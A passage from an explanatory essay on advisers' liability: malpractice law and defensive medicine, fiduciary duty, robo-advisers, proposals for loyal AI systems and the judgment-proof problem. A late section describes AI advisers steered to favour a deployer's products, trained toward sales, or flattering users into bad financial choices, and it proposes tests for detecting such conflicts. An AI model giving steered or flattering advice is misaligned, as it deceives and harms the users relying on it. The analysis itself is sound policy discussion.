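Students who could win the large bonus spent about 40% longer on the questions, so the money did make them try harder. But only the improvement in the first row was statistically significant. Students offered the bonus also still showed anchoring, the tendency for estimates to shift towards an irrelevant number.

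Enke and colleagues suggest that extra effort helps people resist a hasty first answer, which they can often see is wrong once they check it. It doesn't give them a new way of thinking about a problem. Students who spent longer on a question did only slightly better, by about one percentage point per extra minute. They were also fairly confident in their answers, however large the bonus was, so some may have seen no need to try even harder.

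The result surprised people in the field. Before seeing it, 68 researchers and students with relevant training predicted on average that performance would improve by about 25% when the bonus rose from normal to very large.

These numbers don't apply directly to professionals, because the students could win money but not lose it, and they worked alone on short puzzles. A doctor interpreting a test result can look up the figures or ask a colleague, and the threat of losing her licence may push her to do so, but only if she is unsure about the result.

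### Careless, dishonest and mistaken advice

The distinction between careless, dishonest and mistaken advice explains the Nairobi results well, because the bonus corrected some hasty answers but left the harder misunderstandings in place. It also explains why Canadian advisers kept buying expensive funds with their own savings. An AI system that recommends a wrong dose because its training data contained the error would also be mistaken, and taking money from it would not reveal the right dose.

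The laboratory sellers fit too, but partly because the rules made honest error impossible. They also show that having something to lose is not always enough to keep an adviser honest. A seller with a reputation to protect still cheated, because cheating one customer gained her 4 points and risked little future business.

The other three studies are harder to classify. The work of Liu and colleagues leaves it uncertain whether agents sell clients' homes too cheaply. If they do, some may know that a better offer is likely while others never bother to find out, and a stake should help in both cases. The bank chiefs might have been mistaken about the risks or content to let creditors bear them. Obstetricians are the hardest to classify because many decisions about caesareans are close calls, and a doctor who earns more from surgery may come to think that surgery is safer without deciding to mislead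 anyone.

Pay can influence belief in this way elsewhere too. An adviser who has spent ten years earning commissions on expensive funds has an incentive to think well of them, and may believe in them enough to put his own pension into one. If the Canadian advisers formed their views this way, making them share clients' losses would not have helped much, since they already suffered the same losses on their own savings. Ending the commissions might have done more, at least for advisers who did not yet believe in the products they sold.

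## Medical malpractice liability: better care or defensive medicine?

A doctor who fears a lawsuit may take more care. She may also order unnecessary scans or turn away patients who seem likely to sue. Economists have studied malpractice liability unusually closely, mostly in the United States, where states have changed their laws at different times, so researchers can compare doctors working under different rules.

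### From injury to payment

Suppose a 58-year-old smoker has a chest X-ray before a knee operation. It shows a small shadow, but his doctor never orders a follow-up scan, and 14 months later he learns that he has lung cancer. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026), a review of research on American malpractice law, lists four things he must show to win a negligence claim: that the doctor had a duty to care for him, that she fell short of professional standards, that this failure caused his injury, and that he suffered harm for which a court can award damages.

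The duty is usually obvious once a doctor has taken on a patient. To show that the doctor fell short, the patient needs another doctor to testify about what competent doctors do with such an X-ray. Causation may be harder to prove. If the cancer had already spread when he had the X-ray, a scan would have changed little, and he may receive no compensation however careless the doctor was. Damages cover his medical bills and lost wages, as well as his pain and suffering, which lawyers call non-economic damages.

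Most patients in his position never sue. Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2006), in *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation*, cite earlier research showing that the great majority of patients injured by negligence do not. Some presumably never find out that anyone made a mistake. Others cannot find a lawyer. American malpractice lawyers usually take a share of the payment, typically 35%, so a $60,000 claim earns the lawyer $21,000 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. That is not much for a case that may need several expert witnesses. Savliwala and Succi (2014), in *Medical liability system presents hurdles to injured patients*, summarise legal research in which lawyers rejected more than 90% of potential malpractice cases.

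If a lawyer does take the case, she sends a written demand for compensation. The doctor's insurer then collects the records, consults experts and decides whether to pay or fight. Fewer than 1 in 20 claims reach a verdict, according to an article by David Studdert and Mark Hall quoted in gutsandgrowth's *Fewer Malpractice Cases Per National Practioner Data Bank* (2022). About a third end in a settlement that pays the patient, and the rest fail without a trial. Patients lose about 80% of trials. The same article reports that the number of paid claims against American doctors fell by 75% in 20 years.

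The tax adviser's calculation shows how weak the threat of having to pay can become. Her check was worth making only if she had at least a 13% chance of paying for an error. Suppose that 5% of patients injured by a doctor's error make a claim. Studdert and colleagues found that 73% of claims involving an error led to a payment, so the chance that an error leads to a payment would be 0.05 × 0.73, or about 3.7%. About 18% of injured patients would have to claim for that chance to reach 13%. A 3.7% chance can still justify a precaution that takes very little time, such as reading the X-ray report twice, but not one that takes the doctor an hour.

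### How well claims match errors

Studdert and colleagues studied whether the system pays the right patients by having doctors review 1,452 closed claims from five American insurers. The reviewers spent an average of 1.6 hours on each file. They decided whether the patient had suffered an injury, then rated the strength of the evidence for medical error on a six-point scale. The table shows how often claims at each point on the scale led to a payment.

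| Reviewer's view of the evidence | Claims paid |
|---|---|
| Little or no evidence of error | 19% |
| Slight to modest evidence | 32% |
| Close call, probably no error | 52% |
| Close call, probably an error | 61% |
| Moderate to strong evidence | 72% |
| Error virtually certain | 84% |

Payment therefore follows the evidence fairly well. The outcome matched the reviewers' judgement in 73% of claims. The more common mistake was to pay nothing to patients who had been harmed by an error, which happened in 16% of claims. In another 10%, patients received money although there had been no error.

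Payments may have matched errors less closely than these results suggest, because the reviewers could see from the file whether the insurer had paid. Second reviewers also agreed only moderately with the first about whether there had been an error, and agreed least about missed or delayed diagnoses. Earlier research found a weaker match. Studdert and colleagues describe a study of 1,004 anaesthesia claims from the 1970s and 1980s in which 42% of the claims without substandard care led to a payment, compared with 28% of the claims without error in their own sample.

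The process is slow and expensive. On average, patients filed a claim two years after the injury and waited another three for it to close. For every $100,000 that insurers paid out, patients' lawyers took about $35,000 of it, and insurers spent another $19,000 on defence. Patients therefore kept about 55% of what insurers spent. Getting rid of claims that involved no error would not reduce costs much, since they accounted for no more than 16% of the total.

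### What insurance leaves the doctor to fear

Frakes and Jena (2015), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Healthcare Quality?*, note that malpractice premiums are typically not "experience rated", meaning they do not depend on the individual doctor's record of claims. If 1,000 surgeons share an insurance pool and one makes an error that costs the pool $500,000, that surgeon and the other 999 each eventually pay about $500 more.

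Malpractice insurance does not cover the time a doctor spends with lawyers, the damage to her reputation or her distress. ABA Journal's *Most Physicians Will Be Sued for Medical Malpractice, Though Payouts Are Few* quotes the economist Amitabh Chandra, who told a newspaper that "you can't insure against the hassle cost". Patients had sued 31% of American doctors at some point in their careers, according to data from 2016 to 2022, and more than 70% of the suits led to no payment.

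*Burnout, PTSD, and Medical Error*, a review of doctors' mental health, describes a survey of 282 doctors who had recently faced claims. Of these, 56% reported significant psychological reactions, 36% said they now ordered more tests, and 22% said they avoided certain patients. These percentages could be too high, because doctors who found the experience upsetting may have been more likely to respond.

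*Fear and Defensive Medicine* (Fang, Li and Xiang, 2025) provides better evidence by linking malpractice suits to health insurance records in a Chinese city. After a lawsuit, doctors rejected more high-risk patients, operated less, and ordered more diagnostic tests and traditional Chinese medicine, but their patients did no better. The changes spread to departments the suit had not named and faded within ten weeks.

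Fear explains these results better than money does. Doctors responded in much the same way whether the hospital won or lost the case. They responded far more strongly when someone violently attacked a colleague, even though such an attack involves no damages to pay and no information about the quality of their care. If doctors are as afraid after a groundless suit as after a justified one, they have a reason to avoid patients who might sue, but not much reason to avoid mistakes in particular. This fear also has no obvious counterpart when the adviser is an AI system, because the company responsible for it mostly has money to lose.

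### Defensive medicine and how to measure it

Doctors practice defensive medicine when they order tests, give treatments or refuse care to avoid lawsuits rather than to help the patient. Ordering a needless scan for a headache is positive defensive medicine. The negative kind includes refusing to operate on a frail patient who would probably benefit, because his family might sue if he died.

Surveys suggest that defensive medicine is common. In *Malpractice Liability and Defensive Medicine*, a national survey of American neurosurgeons, 72% said they ordered imaging purely to protect themselves and 67% said the same of laboratory tests. But the answers do not show how often they did so, and doctors who dislike malpractice law have a reason to blame it for the tests they order. A neurosurgeon may also have several motives for the same scan, since it might reassure the patient, earn the hospital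 money and occasionally find a tumour.

Defensive habits can also raise the legal standard. American courts have traditionally judged a doctor by what other doctors usually do. If most neurosurgeons order an MRI scan for back pain to protect themselves from lawsuits, a surgeon who relies on a careful examination starts to look negligent.

Estimates of the cost of defensive medicine vary widely. Frakes, in *The Surprising Relevance of Medical Malpractice Law*, cites a congressman's suggestion in 2010 that it took up as much as 26% of American health spending, or about $650 billion a year. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2009 that a national package of liability reforms would save only 0.3% of medical costs by reducing defensive medicine. The two figures measure different things, because a reform that made lawsuits less costly would still leave doctors some reason to fear them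 and practice defensively.

To measure the whole effect of liability, researchers need to compare patients who cannot sue at all with similar patients who can. Frakes and Gruber (2019) found both groups in the US military health system for their paper *Defensive Medicine*. The system's rules at the time of the study were as follows.

| Patient | In a military hospital | In a civilian hospital |
|---|---|---|
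| Active-duty service member | Cannot sue | Can sue |
| Family member | Can sue | Can sue |

Comparing service members in the two kinds of hospital could mislead, because the hospitals differ in other ways and sicker patients may prefer one of them. Frakes and Gruber therefore used the closure of base hospitals, which forced patients to go elsewhere. Suppose that after a closure, spending rises by 2% for family members and 7% for service members. Family members' right to sue has not changed, so the rise in their spending reflects other differences between the hospitals. The extra five percentage points for service members would then be the effect of gaining the right to sue.

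They found "suggestive evidence" that immunity from lawsuits reduced inpatient spending by 5%, without measurable harm to patients. One of the researchers told MedicalResearch.com that fewer diagnostic tests accounted for much of the difference (*Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*).

The 5% figure may understate defensive medicine. The same military doctors treat service members and their families, and a doctor who gets used to ordering a scan for one group may order it for the other. Families treated in military hospitals also have to sue the federal government instead of the doctor, so the doctor's own money is not at stake even with patients who can sue. But service members are younger and fitter than most hospital patients, and immunity might do more harm to frail patients.

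Frakes offers a reason why lawsuits add so little to spending. American doctors often earn more by doing more, so the patients who might need a procedure already get it. A doctor who also fears a lawsuit can only extend the procedure to healthier patients, for whom its risks may outweigh the benefit. He found that liability affected spending more where doctors had weaker financial reasons to overtreat. So a doctor on a salary might practise more defensive medicine than one who charges for every test.

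Evidence from childbirth does not fit the usual prediction that fear of lawsuits leads obstetricians to perform more caesareans. Frakes and Gruber found more caesareans in the military system among women who could not sue. Courtemanche and Garuccio counted results for caesareans, induced labour and episiotomies after states had made malpractice suits harder to win or less valuable, and found ten decreases, ten increases and 30 results with no clear effect. An obstetrician can be sued for operating or for failing to operate, so the threat of a lawsuit does not consistently encourage either choice.

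### Whether liability makes care safer

More tests and fewer operations would be easier to accept if patients came to less harm. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies, published between 1990 and 2019, that compared patients' outcomes where the risk of liability was higher and lower. Some studies covered more than one kind of outcome, so the rows add up to more than 37.

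| Results measured | No association with liability risk | Limited or partial evidence of one |
|---|---|---|
| Childbirth outcomes | 9 studies | 7 studies |
| Deaths outside obstetrics | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as safety and patient satisfaction | 7 | 5 |

Mello and colleagues conclude that greater liability, "at least in its current form", was not associated with better care. Sage and Underhill's *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, an editorial published alongside the review, calls this answer convincing but points out that many of the studies are hard to interpret. In 21 of the 37, the measure of liability risk included the number or cost of claims, or the price of insurance, all of which can rise because care is bad. If lawsuits make hospitals safer but dangerous hospitals attract more lawsuits, the two effects could cancel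 out, and a researcher would find no connection between lawsuits and safety.

Changes in the law are a better test, because legislatures do not make them in response to careless surgeons at one hospital. Researchers most often study caps on non-economic damages. Under a $250,000 cap, a patient to whom a jury awards $300,000 for lost wages and $900,000 for pain receives $550,000 instead of $1.2 million. If the threat of damages makes doctors careful, patients should suffer more injuries after a state adopts a cap.

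Zabinski and Black tested this in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* by looking at hospital safety. They found that some non-fatal injuries became more common after states adopted caps, but deaths did not. This is the most direct evidence that malpractice damages prevent harm. Deaths are a less sensitive measure of safety because most patients who die in hospital would have died however good their care was, whereas a surgical sponge left inside a patient is nearly always the result of a mistake.

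Other researchers disagree. Frakes and Jena found that caps had almost no effect on any of their measures of quality, and their estimates were precise enough to make a large effect unlikely. They also report that Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod found more preventable complications in childbirth after caps, while Toshiaki Iizuka found an increase after certain other reforms but not after caps.

Courtemanche and Garuccio reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence on malpractice reforms. They conclude that caps on damages have reduced the risk of malpractice claims, overall health spending, and the use of services other than diagnostics and obstetrics. They also conclude that caps have increased the supply of doctors and have generally not harmed patients. They infer that some of the care that disappeared was defensive. Individual results vary considerably, and two teams found that caps increased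 one part of Medicare spending. The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members have an interest in fewer lawsuits, paid for the review, which had not been peer-reviewed when it came out in January 2026.

Research on caps has a more basic limit, because it compares more liability with less, rather than with none. If a new law cut the tax adviser's chance of paying for an error from 40% to 20%, she would still be above her 13% threshold and would keep checking. A researcher would find that the law had made no difference, yet she would stop checking if the law abolished liability. *Does Malpractice Liability Promote Patient Safety?* raises the same possibility for doctors, who may respond in much the same way to any risk of liability above some threshold. Their real chance of having to pay is small, but lawsuits are at least as unpleasant and as long as most doctors expect, and that alone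 may keep them above the threshold.

The military study comes closest to showing what happens without liability, and its findings on spending and patient outcomes are reassuring. But it covers one unusual population, and military doctors still answer to their commanders and licensing boards.

Supporters of caps have good evidence that lawsuits cause some unnecessary care and that moderate limits on damages have not caused a detectable rise in deaths. The evidence does not support promises of huge savings, since even complete immunity reduced inpatient spending by only 5%. Defenders of malpractice suits can point to the extra injuries that Zabinski and Black found, but they have little evidence that more suits of the present kind would improve care. They can also argue that, whatever liability does to doctors' behaviour, abolishing it would harm patients who could no longer claim. Courtemanche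 and Garuccio concede that abolition would look like a success on the measures researchers use, because these leave out those patients' losses.

### Changing the standard instead of the penalty

Malpractice law might do little to improve the quality of care. If the standard is what other doctors customarily do, a typical doctor already meets it, so the law gives that doctor no reason to improve. It can still push a careless surgeon towards average practice.

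Frakes and Jena tested what happens when the legal standard of care changes. American states once judged doctors by the customs of other doctors in the same area. Roughly 16 states switched to a national standard during the study period, which was 1977 to 2005 for hospital records. The switch required doctors to do better in states where care had been worse than the national norm, and allowed them to do worse in states where it had been better. Frakes and Jena compare such a reform to a new speed limit, and a damage cap to a smaller fine for speeding.

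Quality improved where the law began to require more of doctors and did not fall where it began to require less. Frakes and Jena (2016) measured quality by deaths in hospital from selected conditions, avoidable admissions, cancer screening and injuries to mothers during childbirth. They put the result more cautiously in the published version than in the draft, writing that quality "may improve" when the standard rises. Still, this is some of the best evidence that malpractice law can make care better. Doctors who already gave good care presumably had other reasons to do so, such as training, habit and hospital rules, which remained when the local standard disappeared.

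A higher standard may also correct errors that a bigger penalty cannot, because a doctor can learn from a lawsuit based on better practice elsewhere that her usual treatment is out of date. Frakes gives the example of heart patients who customarily receive bypass surgery although the best research shows that its risks and costs outweigh the benefits for them. A surgeon judged by custom is legally safer if he operates, but operating could expose him to a lawsuit if he were judged by scientific evidence.

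In 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, revised its statement of the malpractice standard in this direction. According to pslhub's summary of an article in the medical journal *JAMA*, the revision moves away from strict reliance on custom and invites courts to consider evidence-based medicine. The Institute cannot change the law. States may adopt its recommendations slowly or only in part, and for now many courts will rely heavily on what doctors usually do.

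### Whether lawsuits make doctors hide mistakes

The threat of a lawsuit gives doctors a reason to stay silent about their errors, and a hospital cannot learn from an error that nobody reports. A surgeon who tells a patient that she cut the wrong duct, for example, may give him evidence for a claim. Sage and Underhill write that many doctors see a malpractice claim as close to a criminal accusation, which makes them less open.

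But lawsuits also uncover mistakes. Once a patient sues, his lawyer can demand records and question witnesses under oath. *Health and life insurance as an alternative to malpractice tort law* notes that some patients may sue mainly to find out whether anyone was negligent. An honest explanation from the doctor might have made their suits unnecessary, so a doctor who keeps quiet to avoid being sued may make a suit more likely.

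Hyman and Silver, in *The Poor State of Health Care Quality in the U.S.*, dispute the common belief that malpractice suits lead doctors and hospitals to hide errors. Their scepticism is reasonable, because a surgeon who could never be sued might still hide a mistake out of fear for her licence or shame in front of her colleagues. The research on quality does not settle the argument, since it mostly measures deaths, injuries and readmissions rather than how often doctors admit errors, and a count of admissions would miss mistakes that nobody notices.

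Some hospitals have tried to make openness less risky by investigating injuries promptly, explaining what happened and offering compensation without waiting for a lawsuit. Sage and Underhill favour such programmes, and would also make hospitals liable for more of the errors committed inside them. Research increasingly traces medical errors to how hospitals organise care, which hospitals can change, for example by replacing a drug label that keeps misleading nurses. Evidence for alternatives is still limited. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* found only 14 evaluations of liability reforms and quality programmes that met its criteria, and four of them compared results before and after a change without a control group.

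### Compensation without fault in New Zealand

New Zealand has largely separated compensating patients from judging doctors. Since 1974, a public insurer now called the Accident Compensation Corporation has paid people, regardless of fault, for accidental injuries, including many caused by medical treatment. In return, they cannot sue for compensation. The insurer pays for further treatment and replaces up to 80% of lost earnings.

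Before 2005, many patients injured by treatment still had to show that a doctor or nurse had made an error. Parliament removed that requirement, and patients now have to show that treatment caused the injury and that the injury was not a necessary part or ordinary consequence of the treatment. The smoker with the missed shadow would not have to sue his doctor, but he would still have to show that the delay had made his cancer worse. A no-fault scheme therefore does not avoid difficult arguments about causation.

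Doctors in New Zealand still face consequences for poor care. Patients can complain to the Health and Disability Commissioner, an independent official who investigates poor care, and serious cases can go to a disciplinary tribunal that can suspend a doctor or cancel their registration. We can therefore learn from New Zealand that patients can receive compensation without malpractice suits, but not how doctors would behave with nothing to lose. Comparing its injury rates with America's would not isolate the effect of lawsuits, because the two countries also train and pay doctors differently.

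Taxes and levies on earnings fund compensation for treatment injuries. A doctor pays no more when her patient claims, but an American doctor whose premium doesn't depend on her claims record is in nearly the same position.

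## Fiduciary duty: liability for disloyal advice

Unlike a malpractice claim, a claim for disloyalty can succeed even if the advice made the client richer, because it concerns what the adviser gained and did not tell her. Lawyers, trustees and many financial advisers face this liability because they have agreed to act for someone else. Their duty of loyalty forbids them to profit from the role, or to advise where their own interests conflict with the client's, unless the client knows the relevant facts and agrees.

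### Handing over the commission

Suppose an adviser recommends that a widow put $100,000 into a fund. The fund's manager pays him $5,000 for the introduction, and he does not tell her. The fund is a sensible choice, and her investment is worth $108,000 a year later. A negligence claim would fail, since a competent adviser might have picked the same fund and she has lost nothing. But she can still claim the $5,000, even though the fund did well and even if she would have bought it anyway. He could have kept the money only if he had told her about it first and she had consented.

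In 2014, the UK Supreme Court applied this rule to a much larger sum in *FHR European Ventures v Cedar Capital Partners*. Investors had bought a hotel in Monte Carlo for €211.5 million, and the agent who negotiated for them had taken €10 million from the seller without properly telling them. The Court held that the €10 million belonged to the investors.

The rule is strict partly because a client can rarely prove what an unbiased adviser would have recommended. A secret payment is easier to prove because it leaves a bank record.

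But surrendering the commission is a weak deterrent on its own, because it only puts the adviser back where he started. If the widow has a 10% chance of finding out, he keeps, on average, $4,500 of the $5,000. A client who has lost more than the adviser gained, like the one sold a bad pension, can usually claim the loss instead, which is a stronger deterrent. When a client has lost little or nothing, the deterrent has to come from fines, dismissal or the loss of a licence.

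### What the duty does to financial advice

Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, sent trained actors to financial advisers to see what the advisers would do when their interests conflicted with the client's. Schoar (2015), in the statement *Middle Class Economics Forum*, described more than 250 visits in and around Boston. Some actors wanted to chase funds that had recently done well, a mistake that can earn advisers fees. Others already held cheap, well-diversified index funds, which leave an adviser little to earn.

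The advisers tended to encourage the first group's mistake and to talk the second group out of a good portfolio. They strongly pushed actively managed funds, which charge more, in half of the sessions and encouraged index funds in only 7.5%. Schoar said that advisers with a fiduciary duty gave better and less biased advice than brokers, but the duty may not be the reason. Advisers can choose which kind of business to join, and those who dislike selling may prefer the kind with a fiduciary duty.

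State law provides a better comparison, since it imposes the duty on firms whether they want it or not. Courts in some American states hold more financial advisers to a fiduciary duty than courts in others. *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2025) uses these differences to study sales of deferred annuities, contracts that turn savings into income later. The duty raised risk-adjusted returns by 0.25 percentage points. If that gain recurs every year, $100,000 growing at 4.25% instead of 4% is worth about $10,800 more after 20 years.

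The duty also reduced the entry of affected firms by 16%. Whether this is bad for clients depends on why firms stayed away. Paperwork costs a good firm as much as a bad one, so it could discourage both without improving anyone's advice. But if the duty makes bad advice more expensive to give, it mostly discourages firms that clients are better off without. Bhattacharya and colleagues found that both effects mattered. In their simulations, advice kept improving as the duty became stricter, but some savers might struggle to find an adviser at all if fewer firms enter.

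This result is more encouraging than most of the research on malpractice. A duty of loyalty does not correct a sincere belief in a bad product, like that of the Canadian advisers who bought expensive funds with their own savings, but it can still change what advisers sell. A firm that fears claims may stop offering an annuity with a high commission, and then even an adviser who believes in it cannot recommend it.

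### Advisers who keep working after misconduct

Any threat to an adviser's career depends on what happens to advisers who are caught. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) examined records from 2005 to 2015 for about 1.2 million financial advisers across the United States. Of the 23 kinds of event in the public disclosure records, they counted only six as misconduct, including criminal offences, regulatory offences and disputes resolved in the customer's favour.

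About 7% of advisers had a misconduct record, and at some of the largest firms more than 15% did. Roughly a third of those with records were repeat offenders. The median settlement with a customer was $40,000. The table shows what happened to advisers after a year with misconduct and after a year without it, combining figures from a presentation by Egan and colleagues.

| Out of every 100 advisers | No misconduct | Misconduct |
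|---|---|---|
| Stayed with the same firm | 81 | 52 |
| Left and joined another firm within a year | 10 | 21 |
| Left and did not join another firm within a year | 9 | 27 |

Employers were fairly strict, but 73% of offenders kept their jobs or soon found another in the industry. Of those who left their firms, 44% joined another within a year, compared with 52% of leavers with no recent misconduct. The offenders' new employers typically paid less and already employed more people with misconduct records.

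Anyone can look up these records, but many clients do not know they exist. Egan and colleagues suggest that some firms specialise in such clients, while others use their clean records to attract more sophisticated ones. At Oppenheimer & Co., more than one adviser in seven had a misconduct record, compared with roughly one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors. The pattern also held among advisers with a fiduciary duty. The duty can therefore improve the average recommendation even while many advisers who have committed misconduct keep working.

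### The American rule on retirement advice

In American pension law, whether an adviser owes a fiduciary duty can depend on how often he gives advice. In 1975 the Labor Department wrote a five-part test for deciding who is a fiduciary under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, which covers workplace retirement plans. Under that test, someone paid for investment advice is a fiduciary if he regularly recommends investments and shares an understanding with the client that the advice will be a primary basis for decisions and will fit the client's particular needs.

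Suppose a nurse retires with $300,000 in her workplace plan. An insurance agent she has never met persuades her to move it all into an annuity that pays him a 6% commission, or $18,000. This may be the biggest financial decision of her life, but because he advised her only once, he probably is not a fiduciary under the test.

In 2024 the Department issued a rule that would have covered such one-off advice. Industry groups sued, and two federal courts in Texas suspended the rule and then struck it down in March 2026. The US Department of Labor (2026) restored the 1975 test and said it had no current plans to write another rule. It argued that the 2024 version had wrongly covered sales without a relationship of trust, and that other regulators would continue to supervise brokers and insurance agents. The change took effect on 20 April 2026, according to IFEBP's *DOL Vacates 2024 Definition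 of an Investment Advice Fiduciary* (2026).

The Department also withdrew its view that a first recommendation could count as regular advice if it began a continuing relationship, according to Mondaq's *DOL Rolls Back 2024 Fiduciary Rule And 2020 Interpretation Of Five-Part Test* (2026). But firms relying on a 2020 exemption must still tell clients in writing why moving their savings is in their best interest, as Antonakakis explains in *DOL Rollover Requirements Under PTE 2020-02 Remain in Effect* (2026).

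A chatbot that answers a single question about a pension would probably fall outside the restored test too. Its provider could also deny any shared understanding that the user would rely on the answer.

### Automated investment advisers

Some software already gives advice under a fiduciary duty. A robo-adviser uses a client's age, income and attitude to risk to choose and adjust a portfolio, with little human involvement. In the United States, the company that runs it generally has to register as an investment adviser. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the industry, confirmed in 2017 that these companies owe their clients the same fiduciary duty as other registered advisers.

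In 2022 the SEC brought a case against Charles Schwab over its robo-adviser, which charged no advisory fee. The software kept part of each client's portfolio in cash, and Schwab's bank made money by lending that cash. According to the SEC, Schwab did not tell clients that its own analysis showed that holding so much cash would leave them worse off in most market conditions. The company settled without admitting or denying the findings. It gave up $52 million in gains and interest and paid a $135 million penalty.

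The software gained nothing from the cash. People at Schwab had decided how much to hold, and their analysis gave the SEC evidence of what that would cost clients. The penalty also provided a stronger deterrent than surrendering profits alone. If Schwab gained roughly $52 million, a total bill of $187 million would deter a company that thought it had more than a 28% chance of being caught.

### Proposals for loyal AI systems

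Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed in 2016 that the law should treat many online companies as "information fiduciaries". These companies know a great deal about their users, who depend on them and cannot see how the companies use that knowledge. Balkin argued that doctors and lawyers owe special duties for similar reasons, although he thought online companies' duties should be narrower. As an example of disloyalty, he and Jonathan Zittrain described a map service that sends a driver past a pancake restaurant because the restaurant has paid it to.

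Later proposals apply the idea to AI systems. Anthony Aguirre and colleagues argued in 2020 that developers should design AI systems to be loyal to their users and should consider conflicts of interest from the start. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) draws on the law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others, and counts loyalty among the problems AI agents raise. The standard American definition of agency describes a relationship between two persons, so the duty would have to fall on a company rather than on the AI system.

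Kolt doubts that the usual ways of keeping human agents loyal will work well for AI systems. A client can question a broker about a strange trade, but an AI agent might make thousands of trades before anyone looks, for reasons that nobody can interpret. He therefore wants new technical and legal tools to make AI agents' actions visible and assign liability for them.

The surrender of profits could suit AI advice well because it does not depend on proving each user's loss. Suppose a bank pays a chatbot's provider $20 for every customer it sends, and a million people open the bank's savings account on the chatbot's recommendation. Each earns perhaps $15 less interest than they might have elsewhere. Nobody will hire a lawyer over $15, but the provider's accounts show $20 million from the bank, and a regulator or a group of users could try to recover it.

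### Shareholders and advertisers

The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized Balkin's proposal in 2019. They argued that directors already owe duties to the company and its shareholders. They also argued that a company that depends on advertising makes money by collecting users' data and holding their attention, so it could not also be loyal to those users. They feared that calling such companies fiduciaries would make them look trustworthy and reduce the pressure on lawmakers to change how the companies do business.

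Balkin replied that directors have to pursue profit within the law, so a legal duty to users would limit what they may do for shareholders. The example of Schwab supports his point that a company with shareholders can also have a legal duty of loyalty, since Schwab has shareholders and owes fiduciary duties to the clients of its robo-adviser.

Advertising is a harder problem. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT and promised that the ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers. A duty of loyalty could let users enforce that kind of promise. But users might gain very little if a provider could satisfy the duty by disclosing its conflicts of interest. Schoar said that Germany had required financial advisers to explain how they were paid, with no noticeable effect, because it is easy to overwhelm a customer with information.

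According to Schoar, Britain instead banned fund companies from paying advisory firms for performance. She worried that this would favour advisers who belonged to a fund company over independent ones. A ban on paid recommendations by AI systems might have the same flaw, since a provider that also runs a shop could steer users towards its own products without taking a commission.

### Loyalty without interests of its own

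A disloyal human adviser usually wants something, such as a commission or business for her brother's firm. An AI system has no such motives and may have no interests at all, but it can still serve somebody else's. A deployer can secretly instruct it to recommend the house brand. A developer can train it on a measure of success that includes sales, so that it learns to favour whatever sells, even if nobody intended this. Sellers can also post large amounts of praise for a product online, hoping it ends up in the training data.

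The loyalty of such a system has to be judged by its advice rather than its motives. By one possible definition, a system is loyal if its recommendations stay the same when only who profits from them changes. Testers could check this much as Mullainathan and colleagues tested human advisers, but with thousands of invented clients instead of a few hundred visits. For each client, they might ask for advice on the same savings twice, naming the provider's business partner as the seller of a fund in one version and an unconnected company in the other. If the system recommends the fund to 40% of clients in the first version and 15% in the second, the testers have found a conflict of interest.

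This test would miss a bias that appears only in situations the testers did not try. It would also miss flattery, which need not benefit any third party. A system trained to win users' approval might encourage a man to put his savings into his failing restaurant, when loyalty to him would mean giving him advice he does not want to hear.

The duty also depends on whom the system is supposed to serve. An insurer may use a chatbot to negotiate with claimants, just as it may use a human negotiator, and neither has to put the claimant first. The claimant needs to know that the chatbot represents the insurer. The case for a fiduciary duty is much stronger when a company presents its system to users as their own adviser and invites them to rely on it.

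## When the adviser cannot pay: the limits of liability

Schwab was able to pay $187 million for misleading its clients, but most advisers have far less to lose. A client who wins $200,000 from an adviser with $30,000 will collect $30,000 at most. Lawyers call such an adviser judgment-proof, meaning he has too few reachable assets to pay for the harm he may cause. This hurts the client after bad advice, and it can also make bad advice more likely.

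### Why losses beyond an adviser's assets don't count

Shavell set out the standard model in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Someone who has $30,000 and might have to pay $100,000 treats an accident as if it cost $30,000, because he cannot lose more than he has.

Suppose an adviser spends x on care and has assets A. Her client suffers harm H with probability p(x), which falls as x rises, though each extra dollar of care helps less than the last. The best level of care for the two of them together minimises

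x + p(x) × H,

but an adviser who has to pay for any harm she causes minimises

x + p(x) × min(A, H),

where min(A, H) is the smaller of the two amounts. If H is $100,000, another dollar of care is worth spending as long as it cuts the chance of harm by more than 1 in 100,000. An adviser with $30,000 stops as soon as a dollar no longer cuts it by 1 in 30,000.

The tax adviser could spend $200 on a check that cut the chance of a $50,000 error from 4% to 1%. If she has a 50% chance of having to pay for an error, she makes the check only when

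0.03 × 0.5 × A > 200,

so she needs more than about $13,300 to lose. With $10,000, the check saves her $150 on average and she skips it. She would also skip it if the error would cost her client $5 million, although the check would then be worth $150,000 to him.

The $13,300 threshold assumes that she pays for errors whether or not she checked. Under a negligence rule, the check might free her from liability. Her risk of having to pay would then fall from 4% to zero instead of to 1%, and the threshold would fall to $10,000. Shavell concludes that a lack of assets weakens care less under negligence than under strict liability.

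Judgment-proof people may also take on work they should avoid. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million that is considering a nuclear plant. The plant would save it $2 million a year but carry a 1% annual chance of a $1 billion accident. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the company expects to pay only $1 million of it, so it builds the plant.

### How the chances of escaping payment multiply

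Even advisers with plenty of money may never have to pay if nobody catches them. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish injurers who are not caught from those who cannot pay, two problems that economists had often treated as one.

Suppose clients notice 40% of the tax adviser's errors and can prove in half of those cases that the error caused their loss. She still has her assets in 70% of the cases they win and is bankrupt in the rest. She pays five years after the error, so at 8% interest each dollar of damages costs her about 68 cents in money at the time of the error. Each row of the table adds one of these problems to the ones above it.

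| Problem | Effective chance of paying | Assets she must have at risk before she checks |
|---|---|---|
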